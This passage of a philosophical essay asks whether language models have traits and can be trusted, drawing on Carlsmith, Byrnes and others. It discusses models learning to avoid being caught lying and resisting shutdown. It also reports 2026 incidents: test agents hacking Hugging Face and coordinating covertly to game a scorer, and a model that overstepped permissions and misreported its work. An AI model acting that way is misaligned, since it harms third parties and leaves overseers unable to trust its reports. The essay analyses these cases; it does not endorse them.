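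Strawson's other question is whether one can reason with the offender. People often can reason with a model within a conversation. If Anna told Robin that she needed the truth, it would probably give her the figures, and it might be frank for the rest of the chat. But it would still behave as before with the next user, and might do so with Anna the following day, because models remember nothing between conversations unless a product stores notes for them. The man whose feelings about his neighbour changed several times a day was exempt because reasons had no lasting effect on him. By the same reasoning, arguing with a model makes sense during a conversation, but between conversations the only sensible attitude is Strawson's objective one, and the people to argue with are those who write the prompts and train the model.

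### Whether safe motives must resemble human ones

When a person gives a kind reply, others assume it has the same sort of cause as their own kind replies. This assumption may be false for language models, and researchers disagree about how much that would matter.

In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI systems will have a tangle of strange drives that will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. He thinks this would be fatal in a system trusted to remake the world according to its own long-term aims, because even small errors in those aims could ruin the result. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build such a system. He thinks the goal should be systems that follow instructions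 safely, and that the most important motives for this are those that make a system turn down chances to go rogue, such as chances to resist being switched off.

Motives like these concern actions and not outcomes. An honest system, in this sense, won't give a reply that it judges to be a lie, even if refusing means that it will tell five lies later. Such a system often won't fit one utility function that stays the same over time, but Carlsmith doesn't think this is a big problem. He is sceptical of the argument that capable systems must be coherent. He compares an honest system to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software doesn't see cats the way people do, and certain altered images that wouldn't fool a person will fool it, but it may still be reliable enough to use.

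Carlsmith also has some doubts about how strange the motives will be. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from early in their training. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made early humans care about reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. He concedes that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in a new situation. He also accepts that a system pursuing a long-term goal will tend to find ways round any rule that blocks it. For example, if it mustn't lie, it may mislead people without saying anything false. He says that if AI systems are cleverer than people and have strange drives, relying on them to refuse power over humans is extremely dangerous.

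Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is more pessimistic. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces much of human decency to what he calls Approval Reward. The brain rewards us when people are pleased with us, and also when we only imagine that they would be. This is why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. He thinks an AI system wouldn't learn this from ordinary rewards. For example, a robot rewarded whenever someone noticed it following rules would learn to want to be noticed following rules.

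On this account, language models show some of the same decency because they learn by imitating people who have it. Byrnes says that others dispute whether this decency is genuine and whether it will last as models become more powerful, and his own answer is "Beats me". In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, which can take a system only so far. To go well beyond what people already know, a system must search for actions that bring about the results it wants, and that search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". A commenter objects that companies already train language models increasingly by rewarding results, and that a system that started by imitating people might keep human-like goals. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of models work in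 a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this would have to select for results and would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people.

The two views conflict less than they first appear to, because Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems of intermediate ability and Byrnes with ones that go far beyond human knowledge. They disagree mostly about whether rules such as "don't lie" can survive in a system under heavy pressure to get results. For Anna, this means the model's honesty in the chat window is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than a friend's honesty would be. Nobody has the kind of experience with models that lets people guess what an honest friend would do in many situations he has never faced, and even with friends the correlations between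 situations are low.

### Averages over prompts and copies

Averages are easier to collect for models than for people. Anna's colleagues needed hundreds of shifts to learn what she is like on the ward, but a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon.

But the average depends on which prompts go into it. Suppose the model gives a frank answer to 98% of sincere questions in the chat window, and to 40% when it plays Robin in the app. (Vance's promises don't belong in the average, since he isn't answering anyone's sincere question.) If 80% of the questions come through the chat window and 20% through the app, the model is frank 86% of the time. If the app's share grows to 60%, the figure falls to 63%, although the model behaves as before in each setting. On the averaging view, Vranas's employer likewise became a worse man just by hiring more staff.

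Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a trait only relative to a given set of prompts. A model is consistently truthful on that set if repeated samples from it give similar scores. Local evaluations like this suit models well. "Frank when users ask for advice in the chat window" and "flattering as Robin" can both be precise, stable and easy to check. But each describes a model together with its prompt, and may be wrong if either changes. Ward and colleagues also found that in some contexts a model's truthfulness stays the same throughout a conversation, while in others it mirrors what the model has already said. A test that uses only new conversations could miss this.

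Unlike a person, a popular model holds a huge number of conversations at once. A nurse who would deliberately harm one patient in 100,000 will probably never do it, because she won't have that many patients. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, and has ten million conversations a day, gives it about 100 times a day. To find a failure that rare, a tester would need several hundred thousand runs on prompts like the ones that cause it. Testers can measure a model's common failings far better than anyone can measure a person's, but its rare failings matter much more than a person's would, and testers may never see them.

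### Trusting a model

Ajayi and colleagues think that trusting any agent requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. If you can't predict someone's choice in one situation from her choice in a similar one, you can't trust her, however good each choice was. This is close to D'Cruz's view, and it seems right about systems that act on their own in situations nobody has tested, but it is too strong for narrower jobs. Anna can trust a model to translate a menu without knowing whether it values religion and freedom consistently, just as the ward sister can trust Anna with the drug charts.

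However, trusting an agent only in certain matters requires knowing which kind of matter is at hand. Anna's mother knows that it is Sunday, but Anna usually can't see the prompt behind an app, so she can't tell whether its makers asked for candour or cheerfulness. Two apps might look alike and run on the same model, but only one might flatter her. It would help a lot if the makers published their prompts, or if users could read a description of a character's tendencies before relying on it.

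None of the three accounts of trustworthiness fits models neatly. On Hardin's account, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going. Robin won't remember its conversation with Anna and has no reputation of its own at stake in it, only the company's. Companies do want customers to return, but this gives them a stronger reason to do good car repairs than to give good advice, because a driver soon finds out that his brakes don't work, while a user who enjoys flattery may keep coming back for it until her café fails.

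On Jones's account, trustworthiness depends on whether the model treats Anna's reliance on it as a strong reason to come through. Robin might fail this test and the chat assistant might pass it, and researchers could check both by adding "I'm relying on you for this" to some of the messages. Hawley's account concerns commitments, and models have a weakness here that people rarely have. If Robin promises to ask on Friday how the bank meeting went, it may be unable to remember the promise or start a conversation. Hawley's trustworthy person avoids commitments that she can't keep, so a trustworthy Robin would either not make that promise or have software that let it follow through. The same goes for "I'll always be here for you", since the company may retire the model next year.

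Apologies mean less from a model as well. After Anna apologises to her mother for a missed call, she may set an alarm the next week because she remembers how her mother sounded. Robin can apologise eloquently for praising the café plan and then praise an equally bad plan in its next conversation. A change to its prompt would be a much better sign that it will behave differently, and only its makers can make that change.

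So when people say they trust a model, they are probably often relying on the model and trusting the company that made it. If the company that made Robin knew that it praised ruinous plans and didn't tell users, Anna could reasonably feel betrayed by the company. The table compares the four grounds.

| Ground | What it needs | Whether people supply it | Whether models supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
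| Intention | An aim that lasts as long as the act | Nearly always, except when asleep or otherwise unaware of what they are doing | Often, if replies change when the outcome is already certain and not when someone adds an irrelevant remark |
| Motive | A concern that guides the act and would withstand some pressure | Often, though the depth varies and observers misjudge it | Their replies can give weight to someone's interests, but whether a concern lies behind this is unknown |
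| Average of many acts | Conduct that repeats when similar situations recur | Yes in familiar settings, much less across different ones | Yes for one version of a model under one kind of prompt, and researchers can measure it far more precisely |
| Fitness to be trusted | Reliability in the matter at hand, and some response to being counted on or to having made a commitment | Yes in some matters | Reliability in some tasks, but few commitments that last beyond a conversation |

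### Two verdicts from 2026

Investigators and companies already make judgments like these. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The testers had put the agents in separate environments, but the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents had done it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is their report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

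According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR inferred that the agents wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that they had soon found a way to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This is a judgment about intention and, to some extent, motive. In Ward's terms, the break-in was a means, and the agents would presumably have left Hugging Face alone if they had already known how the scorer worked. METR's account suggests that they were indifferent to the company, if that word applies to them, as a burglar is to the people whose window he breaks. It doesn't suggest that they wanted to hurt the company.

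Carlsmith and Byrnes could both find support here. Carlsmith observes that when current systems misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can easily understand, such as finishing a task. Wanting to pass a test is another such reason. But trying to get a scorer to accept a cheat is also close to what Byrnes fears, a system that cares about the score rather than what it was supposed to measure.

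This verdict has limits that a verdict on a human burglar might not have. According to noze, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" is at best true of many of them. Because the agents could exchange messages, hundreds could quickly act on one agent's idea, and their acts were no more independent than those of people in a crowd. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the investigators couldn't take the agents' records at face value. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. That is Arpaly's question about depth, and investigators could answer it for a model by running the agent again.

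The second verdict was OpenAI's own. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reported on 29 September, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had dropped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In tests, the model sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done. Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

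This judgment is about whether the model is fit to be trusted, and it doesn't depend on knowing the model's motives. An employer could reach the same conclusion about a temporary doctor who kept prescribing drugs he wasn't licensed to prescribe and wrote misleading notes, without deciding whether he was greedy or just overconfident. Overstepping is also worse when combined with misleading reports. If an agent reports honestly that it overstepped, someone can undo the damage and tighten its permissions, but nobody can rely on misleading reports to find out what it did.

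OpenAI based its decision on how often the model failed in tests, and the failures were presumably a minority of the runs. If the company had cared only about average behavior, it might have released the model. Its standard seems to have been closer to the one hospitals apply to nurses, where a few serious breaches outweigh a long good record. The decision applies only to this version of the model. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model as the starting point for further training, and the company would then have to judge the resulting model afresh.
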